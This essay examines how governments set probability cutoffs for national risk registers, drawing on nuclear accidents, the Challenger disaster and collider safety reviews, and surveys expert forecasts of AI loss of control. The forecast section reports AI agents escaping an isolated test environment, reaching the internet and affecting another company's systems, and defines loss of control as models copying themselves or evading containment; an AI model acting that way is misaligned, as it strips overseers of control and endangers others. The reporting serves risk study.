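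Weitzman called this the *dismal theorem*. He thought it showed that a cost-benefit analysis of climate policy depends largely on what the analyst assumes about extreme outcomes, even if those assumptions are hidden in a technical choice. He did not conclude that governments should spend without limit.

William Nordhaus, an economist known for his models of climate change, agreed that unlikely extremes deserve attention but argued in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under special conditions. It requires the distribution of consumption to have a fat enough tail, which a fat tail for temperature alone does not guarantee. The theorem's argument also implies that people would pay nearly everything to remove an infinitesimal chance of losing all their consumption, which real societies do not do. Society could also learn that warming was unusually fast and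 cut emissions before the worst happened.

Weitzman acknowledged that an upper limit on the possible loss makes the expected loss finite. But the result then depends on where the analyst sets the limit, which the data cannot settle. Nordhaus's criticism is convincing against the infinite result, but it does not remove the dependence on extreme assumptions. An infinite expected loss would also be useless for ranking national risks, since any two risks that had infinite expected losses would tie. A national assessment that counts deaths has a natural limit, the population, but its results can still depend mostly on the disasters that come closest to that limit.

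### Objections to weighing by severity

Scenario B's score depends on guesses about its death toll and its yearly chance. If the true figures were two million deaths and a 1 in 2 million chance a year, B's expected harm would be 1 death a year, below A's. People would be unlikely to discover the mistake from experience, because B would almost certainly not happen in anyone's lifetime under either set of figures. Hilton reported that risk assessors in business warn against relying on cost-benefit analysis when likelihoods are highly uncertain, because the analysis gives a false impression of precision.

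Guesses can also be self-serving. Hilton's interviewees worried that departments exaggerated or played down risks to influence their priority. Under a severity-weighted method, a department could raise a risk's score just by describing a more extreme version of it. In the case of AI, Khlaaf and West similarly accused companies and some safety organisations of using "speculative 'existential' risks" and a supposed arms race to decide for themselves which risks society should tolerate. They also cited Starr's view that autocracies typically decide automatically by expected cost, whereas democracies also consider what the public values.

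These are good reasons to have independent experts review the largest estimates and to keep the decision with ministers. They are weaker reasons for a probability cutoff, which also depends on a guess. A department that wanted to keep a danger off the list could understate its probability, and then nobody would have to estimate how many people it could kill.

Another dispute is over whose lives to count. Suppose an event has a 1 in a million annual chance of killing everyone on Earth. Its expected harm is about 70 deaths a year in Britain and about 8,000 worldwide. If a trillion more people would otherwise have lived, and their lives count equally, the figure is about a million a year. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that killing everyone would be far worse than killing 99 per cent of people, because it would also prevent all future lives. Others think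 that people who never exist lose nothing.

A government can leave this question open when it decides which risks to assess. The UK government's impact scores focus mainly on harm within the country, and on that basis the event still has 28 times the expected harm of scenario A. The dispute matters more when officials decide how much to spend, because counting future people could justify almost any cost, which is the problem of fanaticism again.

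Severity-weighting might also lead officials to neglect common disasters. If they divided a budget between A and B in proportion to expected deaths, B would get almost 98 per cent of it. The public would reasonably object when A happened and the country was unprepared. But expected harm measures the size of a danger, not how much a precaution would reduce it. Suppose £10 million could reduce the deaths from A by 20 per cent or the deaths from B by 0.1 per cent. Spending it on A would save an average of 0.5 lives a year, and spending it on B would save 0.1. This comparison, which requires officials to assess both dangers, would lead them to choose A even though B is the larger one.

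### Cutoffs that fall as severity rises

A government could keep a cutoff but lower it for deadlier scenarios. For instance, it could keep 1 in 100,000 a year for a scenario with 1,000 deaths and adjust the figure in proportion to N, the number of deaths:

cutoff = 1/100,000 × 1,000/N

This rule admits any scenario with an expected harm of at least 0.01 deaths a year. For scenario B the cutoff would be 1 in 2 billion, so B would pass easily, but so would many far-fetched disasters. Officials could keep those out by adding a floor, a probability below which no scenario is admitted, or by using a gentler slope, so that the cutoff falls more slowly as severity rises. The table compares a fixed cutoff with three versions of this rule.

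| Deaths | Fixed cutoff | Falls in proportion to deaths | In proportion, with a floor of 1 in 10 million | Falls with the square root of deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 million |
| 1 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 3.2 million |
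| 20 million | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2 billion | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 14 million |

All three sliding versions admit B, but only the one with neither a floor nor a gentler slope admits the impact of a ten-kilometre asteroid, which has a probability of about 1 in 100 million a year. The sliding versions would also help to keep the list short by removing some minor entries. For example, an accident with a 1 in 20,000 chance of killing ten people passes the fixed cutoff but fails all three sliding ones.

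A floor is as arbitrary as any other cutoff, but it limits what officials can miss. With a fixed cutoff of 1 in 100,000, a scenario that would kill all 70 million people in Britain could have an expected harm of almost 700 deaths a year and still go unassessed. With a floor of 1 in 10 million, no excluded scenario could have an expected harm of more than 7 deaths a year.

To apply a sliding cutoff, officials need to estimate a scenario's death toll before deciding whether to include it. An estimate within a factor of ten would usually be enough. To avoid the partition problem, they should also state the probability of a whole class of events, such as any laboratory accident that kills at least a million people.

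### A separate list for the worst risks

The Lords' idea of a short list for very severe risks would let officials drop the minimum probability for those risks. They could admit only scenarios worse than anything the country already plans for, which in 2023 would have meant more than about 840,000 deaths. They could also limit the list to ten entries, so that a new scenario had to replace a weaker one. Officials would choose entries by expected harm and the quality of the evidence. The rest of the assessment could keep its ordinary cutoff.

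Officials would still have to decide when a candidate is worth studying, which they could do by comparing the study's cost with its expected benefit. At HSE's £1.65 million a life, scenario B's expected harm of 100 deaths a year is valued at £165 million a year. Suppose a study costs £200,000 and has a 1 per cent chance of leading to a cheap precaution that reduces the harm by 1 per cent. Its average benefit is £16,500 a year, or £330,000 over twenty years, which exceeds its cost. On the same assumptions, studying a disaster that would kill 20 million people would be worth the cost only if its annual chance were at least about 1 in 330,000. If the study had a 10 per cent chance of finding the precaution, the threshold would be about 1 in 3.3 million.

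## Whether probabilities this small can be estimated

A cutoff of 1 in 100,000 a year works only if someone can tell a scenario with an annual chance of 1 in 50,000 from one with a chance of 1 in 200,000. Only the first exceeds the cutoff, but an official could work a whole career without seeing either happen. Analysts estimate such probabilities by counting past events, combining the failure rates of components, or asking experts.

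### Counting past events

Britain has had many floods, so officials can estimate their frequency fairly well by counting them. Counting is much less informative about an event that has never happened. By convention, statisticians reject any annual chance that would make such a quiet record less than 5 per cent likely. After *n* years without the event, the largest annual chance left is about 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three. To support a figure of 1 in 100,000 by counting alone, officials would need this many years without the event:

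n = 3 ÷ (1/100,000) = 300,000

That is about as long as our species has existed. Fifty years without a catastrophe support only the conclusion that the annual chance of one is below about 6 per cent.

The rule gives an upper limit, not an estimate, and the true chance could be zero. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that drug regulators who use the limit to classify side effects may make some look more common than they are. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* adds that researchers should ask how thoroughly anyone looked for the event, and the same question applies to officials using old records.

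Pooling records from similar sites helps less than it seems to. If 3,000 similar chemical plants each ran for a century without a disaster, their 300,000 plant-years would support an annual disaster probability of 1 in 100,000 for one plant, but not for the whole country. Estimates for asteroids and huge eruptions have a firmer basis because geologists can count craters and layers of ash going back millions of years, but a new technology has no such record.

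Officials do not always use the records they have. According to Hilton, they added volcanic ash to the British assessment only in 2012, after eruptions in Iceland in 2010 and 2011, although evidence from the 1700s had suggested that such an event was highly probable.

### Multiplying failure rates

When nobody has seen an accident, engineers can divide it into steps that people have seen. An *event tree* starts with a fault, such as a burst pipe, and follows what happens if each safety system works or fails. A *fault tree* starts with a failure, such as the loss of cooling, and traces the combinations of broken parts and human mistakes that could cause it. The failure rates of the parts come from operating and maintenance records, as *Is Core Damage Frequency an Informative Risk Metric?* (2021) explains. Suppose a pipe bursts once in 1,000 years and each of two emergency pumps fails one time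 in 100. If the failures are independent, the annual chance that the pipe bursts and both pumps fail is:

1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000,000

The engineers have reached an estimate of one in ten million without observing anything rarer than once in 1,000 years. But if one pump failure in 20 has a cause that disables both pumps, such as a flood, the accident is about six times as likely as they estimated, and they could not learn this from records of single pumps.

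In *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2012) compared such calculations with the history of nuclear power. Analysts typically put the chance of damage to a reactor's core between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 a year. Even at the higher figure, the world should have had about one such accident in its 10,000 to 15,000 reactor-years. It had three to five, depending on how one counts the Fukushima reactors. The calculations also implied about 0.1 large releases of radioactive material, but there were two to four. Sornette and colleagues warned that such small counts cannot support firm conclusions, but also found that analysts neglect cascades, in which one failure sets off others.

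The errors came mostly from what analysts left out. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) compares the first detailed American study, which predicted one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, with the world's record of three in about 15,000, or one in 5,000. The study did not consider inadequate control-room instruments like those at Three Mile Island. At Chernobyl, where the Soviet reactor was unlike the American ones, operators took actions that no analysis of the time included. Only Fukushima resulted from a kind of risk that the study had covered, and one accident in 15,000 reactor-years is close to the prediction.

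According to *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015), specialists defend their method by arguing that the calculations were sound but limited in scope. That is a fair defence of the engineering, which mainly helps designers find weak points. It is less useful to an official applying a cutoff, who needs the total chance of a disaster from every cause, including those that nobody listed.

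Wheatley and colleagues instead collected 174 nuclear accidents of all sizes and extrapolated from them. Since 1980, accidents with ten times the damage have been only about 3.5 times rarer. In 2015 they estimated a 50 per cent chance of an accident at least as costly as Fukushima within 50 years. This approach doesn't require a list of causes, but it assumes that future reactors will be comparable to past ones. The industry, however, changes its designs and procedures after every major accident.

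### The space shuttle

Expert judgement is part of every fault tree, because somebody has to decide what to include. For an unprecedented event, such as losing control of an AI system, the estimate may rest almost entirely on judgement. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that this differs from ordinary engineering only in degree, since the engineers who worried about the space shuttle *Challenger* had no large statistical trials to rely on either.

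The space shuttle *Challenger* broke up after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official investigation, the physicist Richard Feynman reported that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while NASA managers put it at 1 in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that at the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

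In 135 flights, NASA lost two shuttles, *Challenger* and, in 2003, *Columbia*. The chance of two or more losses would have been about one in a million if the managers' estimate had been right, and 39 per cent if the engineers' had been.

The managers had access to better evidence. A safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, the type used for the shuttle's boosters. Feynman thought a failure rate of 1 in 50 was reasonable for mature designs, and that special care might bring it slightly below 1 in 100. NASA officials replied that those rockets had carried no people, and that because the shuttle did, its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". They apparently confused how safe the shuttle needed to be with how safe it was.

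They were also too reassured by past success. The shuttle had flown safely 24 times before *Challenger*'s last launch, but by the rule of three, 24 safe flights rule out only a risk above about 1 in 8 per flight. On some of those flights, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the boosters' joints. One seal had eroded to a third of the depth at which tests showed it would fail, and officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the designers had not meant the seals to erode at all, so any erosion was a sign that something was wrong.

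The engineers' figure was probably too low for the early flights. Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, used 30 years of flight experience to recalculate the risk and found that the first flight had a 1 in 12 chance of killing its crew, as Benjamin and colleagues report. Predictions made without this experience had ranged from 1 in 35 to 1 in 10,000. Hamlin also found that the risk barely fell during the first 25 flights, because NASA had not dealt with its main causes.

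IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* concluded that NASA should have made more use of probabilistic risk assessment. This would have helped, but Benjamin and colleagues estimated that a detailed analysis just before the *Challenger* accident would still have understated the risk about fivefold.

### When the argument itself may be wrong

A calculated probability is correct only if the calculation is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, expressed this as a formula. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the safety argument is sound:

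P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

P(X|A) is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound, which is the figure that a safety report gives. P(X|not A) is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. Suppose a report calculates a chance of one in a billion, the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and a catastrophe would have a 1 in 1,000 chance if it were:

P(X) = (1/1,000,000,000 × 999/1,000) + (1/1,000 × 1/1,000) ≈ 1/1,000,000

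The total probability is about a thousand times the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. Lowering the calculated figure further would hardly change the total.

The same reasoning can move a scenario across the British cutoff. Suppose officials calculate an annual chance of 1 in 200,000, with the same 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw. If the chance of the catastrophe given a flaw is 1 in 100, the total is about 1 in 67,000, which is above the cutoff. If that chance is 1 in 1,000, the total is about 1 in 167,000, which is below it.

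Flaws in scientific work are common enough to affect estimates of very small probabilities. Ord and colleagues cited an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all of them were scrutinized as closely as papers in leading journals. They divided errors into those of theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin made an error of theory when he estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because physicists did not yet know about radioactive heating. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15 because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because of a calculation error in which one program used imperial units and another used metric ones.

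These examples do not establish the error rate for a risk assessment that several teams have checked, and many errors are too small to affect the conclusion. Tiny probabilities can also sometimes be calculated with confidence. A lottery's organisers, for example, can calculate a one in ten million chance because they designed the mechanism and can test it.

Ord and colleagues argued that when the calculated chance of a catastrophe is already tiny, a flaw in the calculation is more likely to mean that the danger is larger than that it is smaller, because almost any alternative is higher. They added that even if their own method had a 90 per cent chance of being wrong, a reader should still raise an estimate of one in a billion to about one in ten million.

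P(X|not A) is harder to estimate because there is seldom any evidence for it. People will assign it a tiny value if they think the disaster has no plausible cause, but not if they find the cause credible. The formula can therefore show where two experts disagree, but not who is right.

### The collider safety reviews

Particle physicists faced this problem in 1999, when Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State was preparing a collider called RHIC. Some people feared that it might create a *strangelet*, a hypothetical particle that could convert the whole Earth into similar matter. The laboratory commissioned a review, which Jaffe, Busza and colleagues later published as *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*. They argued that a dangerous strangelet would have to meet four conditions, each of which physicists considered unlikely. They also noted that cosmic rays, fast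 particles from space, had caused similar collisions on the Moon for billions of years without destroying it.

The reviewers used the Moon's survival to calculate upper bounds on the risk over the collider's planned ten years. In their first version, they wrote that bounds of about 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 50,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". The physicist Adrian Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, thought no sane person would use such numbers to reassure the public. The reviewers withdrew the phrase and refined their calculations, but their weakest bound was still about 1 in 100,000. Kent noted that, with six billion people alive, this bound allowed for up to 60,000 expected deaths. The bound is also about one in a million a year, which is well below the British admission cutoff.

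Kent stressed that these figures were upper bounds, and that the true risk might be zero. But he argued that anyone relying on a bound alone should ask whether they would proceed if the risk were exactly that high. In a 2015 note, he added that the Moon would have had about a 37 per cent chance of surviving even if the risk had equalled the stated bound. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, the rule of three gives a bound three times as high. In the same note, Kent corrected his own article, which had doubled one of the reviewers' figures.

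Jaffe and colleagues replied in effect that the bounds were not their main argument. Critics could defeat the evidence from the Moon by assuming, for example, that only gold nuclei produce strangelets, but such assumptions would not make a strangelet at RHIC any more likely. They wrote that no limit was possible with "arbitrarily poor physics assumptions". In terms of the formula, they thought the risk would remain tiny even if the argument from the Moon failed. This is a reasonable position for physicists who trust the theory, but the reassurance therefore came more from their judgement than from the published number.

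A separate analysis for RHIC did contain an error. It used the survival of stars and planets to put the risk below about one in 500 million a year. But people can exist only on a planet that has survived, so they would observe a surviving Earth even if most planets perished. According to Ord and colleagues, the collider had run for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed this gap in such arguments. Their correction lowered the bound to one in a trillion a year.

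In Europe, the CERN laboratory's Large Hadron Collider raised a similar fear about microscopic black holes. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) calculated that cosmic rays striking Earth had already produced collisions equivalent to about 100,000 of the collider's full research programmes. By the rule of three, that evidence alone would support only an upper limit of about 1 in 33,000 on the risk per programme. The reviewers therefore also considered the Sun and other stars, where cosmic rays had produced the equivalent of some 10^31 programmes.

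CERN's safety case used several arguments, so that one could fail without leaving the case unsupported. Theory predicts that tiny black holes would evaporate. If they did not, charged ones made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth and the Sun, which still exist, and neutral ones would have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Ord and colleagues praised this layered approach but thought CERN needed further analysis. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths and the safety case had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, they calculated, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent. Nobody had made a case for a figure that low.

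Some physicists were far more confident. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Michelangelo Mangano, one of CERN's reviewers, spoke of a probability below 10^−40. No human argument is that reliable, even if its conclusion is correct. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) notes that CERN's 2003 review relied on evaporation, that the 2008 review added the evidence from stars, and that a CERN committee called the 2008 review "proof" of safety. The added evidence strengthened the case, but the change also showed that the earlier assurance had depended on evaporation, which nobody had observed.

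### Excluding a risk on a guess

These cases support Hilton's complaint that a cutoff forces officials to exclude risks because of speculative estimates. A department that estimates the risk from a new technology at 1 in 200,000 may have no good reason to prefer that figure to 1 in 20,000.

A government could admit uncertain risks and still exclude some, even though every imaginable disaster is uncertain. Ord and colleagues considered an extreme case, the possibility that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. Nobody can disprove it, but no plausible mechanism connects the two, and *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to be disastrous, so the possibilities cancel out. For less absurd scenarios, officials could apply a test of credible evidence, like the American rule of 1986, and judge the proposed mechanism instead of a guess at a very small probability.

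### Working with uncertain estimates

Officials could record a range, as Dutch analysts do, but they would still need a rule for comparing it with the cutoff. Suppose experts think the annual chance of a disaster is equally likely to be 1 in 10,000, 1 in a million or 1 in 100 million. The middle estimate is well below the cutoff, but the average, about 1 in 30,000, is above it. The average is the better guide because it is the overall chance of the disaster given what the experts believe. An official who asks only for a best guess will probably get the middle figure and so exclude the disaster.

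Another option is to score the quality of the evidence behind each estimate. Hilton recommended this idea, which comes from the British government's 2012 Blackett review of high-impact, low-probability risks. Two scenarios might both have an estimate of 1 in 200,000, one based on a long geological record and the other on a single expert's opinion. The scores could help officials decide to exclude the first and study the second. Departments should not score their own evidence, however, because they might overrate it, as NASA's managers presumably would have.

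Officials could also add a margin for causes that analysts have missed. Benjamin and colleagues found from the history of rockets and reactors that the total risk of a new system was often 3 to 10 times the risk from known causes. If a tenfold margin applied to national risks, officials could confidently place a risk under a cutoff of 1 in 100,000 only if its calculated chance was below 1 in a million. Even a tenfold margin might be too small, because it comes from systems that failed often enough for people to count the failures.

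Better checking can reduce the uncertainty. If two safety arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed and share no assumptions, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. In practice, such arguments often share assumptions, as Kent observed of the theoretical and cosmic-ray arguments for RHIC's safety. Kent's companion paper, *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, recommended that a separate group act as devil's advocate and look for flaws in the safety case. Near misses also provide evidence long before a catastrophe. Feynman argued that a shuttle with a substantial chance of failure would show troubles along the way, as the shuttle did when its seals eroded.

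Assessing vulnerability instead of likelihood, as Hilton proposed, avoids much of the problem. Officials cannot observe how often a solar storm will disable the electricity grid, but they can test how long a hospital runs on its generator. Hilton also considered it an advantage that a vulnerability assessment does not depend on the time horizon.

Likelihood still matters when money is short. If a hospital is equally vulnerable to a flood and a solar storm but can afford to prepare for only one, its managers need some idea of which is more likely. A rough comparison is often enough, because they can choose correctly between 1 in 50 and 1 in 5,000 even if both estimates are wrong by a factor of five. Applying an admission cutoff requires much more precision, and the estimates available for it are usually much less accurate.

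## What experts forecast about losing control of AI

Nobody has yet permanently lost control of an AI system, so every published probability of it is based on people's judgement. These estimates range from under 1 in 10,000 to over 95 per cent, partly because people disagree about AI and partly because they were forecasting different events over different periods.

### What counts as losing control

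*Loss of control* means that AI systems act outside anyone's control and that regaining control is very costly or impossible. The definition doesn't require any harm, so an AI system that had copied itself onto computers around the world and that nobody could remove would qualify even if it had not hurt anyone.

Researchers have used both looser and stricter definitions of losing control. An Australian study, summarised by its researchers in The Strategist's *AI's national-security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025), defined it as a laboratory losing control of a model because the model copied itself, repeatedly improved itself or got past containment measures. Paul Christiano, a former head of AI safety at a US government agency who now sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, prefers the stronger term *takeover*, in which AI systems pursue goals and decide what happens on Earth.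 Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano said a person who wanted to stop them would be as ineffective as one trying to stop the US military.

An incident in July 2026 fits the looser definition but not the stricter one. Fakti's *Paul Christiano* (2026) recounts how AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped an isolated environment, reached the internet and affected the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. About 700 agents took part and coordinated their actions. Bypassing containment is enough to meet the Australian definition. But OpenAI could still change how it tested and protected its agents afterwards, so humans had not lost the ability to stop them.

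Most surveys ask about harm from AI in general, which overlaps only partly with loss of control. A terrorist could cause an AI catastrophe without anyone losing control of the AI, for example by using an obedient system to design a deadly virus. An AI takeover might also leave most people alive but permanently powerless, which would count as disempowerment but not extinction.

### Forecasts from 2022 and 2023

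The best-known figures come from the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which covered 2,778 researchers who had published at leading conferences. Some were asked how likely it is that progress in AI will lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Kauk (2026) reports in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* that 1,321 researchers answered this question, with a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. The mean is higher because some researchers gave very high figures. The middle 90 per cent of answers ranged from 0 to 70 per cent.

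The question had no deadline, so one researcher may have been thinking of the next twenty years and another of the next thousand. It also covered every way AI might cause the outcome, including deliberate misuse.

The same survey had several other questions about very bad outcomes. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8 and 51.4 per cent of researchers gave at least a 10 per cent chance to outcomes as serious as extinction. The lower figure matches the result of a question that assumed AI would eventually outperform humans at every task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that, on that assumption, 38 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome that was "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)".

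A year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October 2022, 89 experts and 80 *superforecasters* (people with an excellent record of predicting geopolitical events) made forecasts and tried to persuade one another. The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10 per cent of the world's population within five years. Hadshar reported, in a summary written with the institute, that superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 2.13 per cent, while AI experts put it at 12 per cent.

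The superforecasters' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.38 per cent, and the AI experts' was 3 per cent. Ezra Karger, the tournament's lead researcher, said in a podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *#200*, that superforecasters put the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 at 1 per cent and experts put it at 6 per cent.

The Forecasting Research Institute then brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI to find out what divided them. The "concerned" participants, all experts in the field, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent. The "skeptical" participants, mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12 per cent. The institute chose the participants for their disagreement, so their estimates do not represent expert opinion as a whole. Still, these well-informed people discussed the same arguments at length,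 and the two groups' estimates continued to differ by a factor of about 170.

### Forecasts since 2025

The Australian study is the closest to a national risk assessment because it used the British method. In 2025 its researchers asked 64 experts how likely each of five AI threats was to cause at least "moderate" harm within five years, meaning more than nine deaths or more than $20 million in economic cost. The experts put the probability for loss of control at 10 to 20 per cent. They worked on AI and public policy at universities, law firms and AI laboratories, according to Australians for AI Safety's *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (2025).

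The threshold of ten deaths is low enough that one serious accident could meet it. The researchers wrote that loss of control was comparable, in both likelihood and consequences, to a pandemic in the British assessment. This comparison is loose because the Australian likelihood covers any loss of control that kills at least ten people, while the British one is for a pandemic in which up to half the population falls ill. The researchers also favoured a new Australian law on AI, which is a reason for people with no position on the question to repeat the study.

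A larger study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), came from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and the University of Queensland. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. The researchers recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and held three rounds between September and November 2025. Of the 826 people whose invitations they could track, 20 per cent completed the survey.

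The experts considered 24 risks but rated only those they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. The risk closest to loss of control was AI misalignment, in which AI systems pursue goals that people did not intend. On average, the experts put the chance that misalignment would cause "catastrophic" harm by 2030 at about 17 per cent if organisations and governments took no further precautions, and at 9 per cent if they took practical and cost-effective ones. For AI with dangerous capabilities, a risk that partly overlaps with misalignment, the average estimate was 21.5 per cent without further precautions.

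Those figures are much higher than the tournament's, partly because "catastrophic" covered much more. MIT FutureTech's published wording includes over a million deaths, but also $100 billion in financial loss or the worldwide collapse of democracy. The researchers told the experts to use the highest severity level that applied. A financial crash with no deaths could therefore count, so the 17 per cent is not the chance that misaligned AI kills a million people.

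The answer format may also have raised the figures. The experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. Every one of the 24 risks, including exposure to toxic content, got at least a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe, even with precautions. People may put a few points in each level whatever the subject. If that habit explains the 5 per cent, the 9 per cent for misalignment is less alarming than it looks.

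The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the ninth round, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The median expert gave a 62 per cent chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70 per cent and the median member of the public 35 per cent. Panellists most often expected such an event to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, which means much of this probability is for harm without any loss of control.

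The panel also considered an AI catastrophe that would kill more than 10 per cent of people within five years. Its answers depended heavily on how fast AI improves by 2030. In the "slow" scenario, AI is a capable assistant to human workers, while in the "rapid" one it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks.

| Experts' median chance of an AI catastrophe | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
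|---|---|---|
| by 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| by 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| by 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The institute summarised this as a fivefold difference, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the difference is more than twelvefold. Panellists thought that faster progress would leave governments and society less time to adapt. Some still doubted that a disaster would reach the 10 per cent threshold, because they expected smaller disasters to prompt governments to act first.

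The table below puts the main results next to each other, from the mildest event to the most severe.

| Event | Period | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| loss of control with more than nine deaths or $20 million in cost | five years from 2025 | 64 experts, Australia | 10–20% |
| any AI-driven event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | to 2050 | panel, 2026 | experts 62%, superforecasters 70% |
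| "catastrophic" harm from misalignment | 2025–2030 | Delphi experts, 2025 | about 17%, or 9% with precautions |
| AI kills at least 10% of people within five years | to 2100 | tournament, 2022 | superforecasters 2.13%, AI experts 12% |
| AI kills more than 10% of people within five years | to 2100 | panel experts, 2026 | 2% with slow progress, 10% with rapid |
| extinction or permanent disempowerment | none stated | 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | median 5%, mean 16.2% |
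| extinction caused by AI | to 2100 | tournament, 2022 | superforecasters 0.38%, AI experts 3% |

Only the Australian result is explicitly about loss of control. The misalignment result is closely related, but the others also include harm that people deliberately cause with AI.

### What individual researchers have said

Some of the most alarming recent estimates come from people at AI companies. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI 'risks'* reported that in September 2026 Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, wrote on social media that AI could kill all humans, adding, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He was responding to the resignation of a colleague, Jacob Coxon, who had accused Anthropic and OpenAI of not acting responsibly. Hubinger's estimate is for extinction, the most severe outcome in the table, and its deadline is decades earlier than the tournament's.

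Other researchers gave higher estimates that autumn. According to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of human extinction at about 50 per cent but gave no timeframe. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70 per cent within three years, assuming governments do not regulate AI and companies do not agree to slow down.

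Christiano has given several forecasts of an AI takeover, which cover different periods and conditions. In the Toronto lectures he spoke of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He put the chance for the next year at about 10 per cent, according to *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026). The introduction to the published lectures, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), reports that he thought the eventual chance would be "something like a coin flip" if companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could.

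Christiano's figure of 1 in 3, reported in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), is easy to confuse with these. It is the chance that, without any slowdown, an AI system *able* to overthrow a government will exist within a year. If this figure and the 10 per cent were based on the same pace of development, together they would imply about a 30 per cent chance of a takeover once such a system existed. Christiano said he had no quantitative model behind his estimate, so these numbers are best read as a careful person's judgement.

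Two estimates from earlier years are less specific, giving no deadline or number of deaths. In 2023 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, spoke of a "twenty percent probability that it turns out catastrophic". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has given a 10 to 25 per cent chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization".

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio, is at the other extreme and has long dismissed fears of extinction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists his estimate of existential risk from AI as under 0.01 per cent, and that of the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about the danger, as over 95 per cent. Averaging such a list would combine estimates of extinction, takeover and unspecified catastrophe, for periods from one year to forever.

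### Who answers and how researchers ask

People who worry about AI are more likely to spend an hour on a survey about its dangers. Saeri and colleagues acknowledged this about their own panel, which some experts joined by nominating themselves. Because experts rated only the risks they specialised in, the misalignment figure comes from people who chose to work on misalignment or knew a lot about it. These specialists may worry about misalignment more than other AI experts do, though they may also be right.

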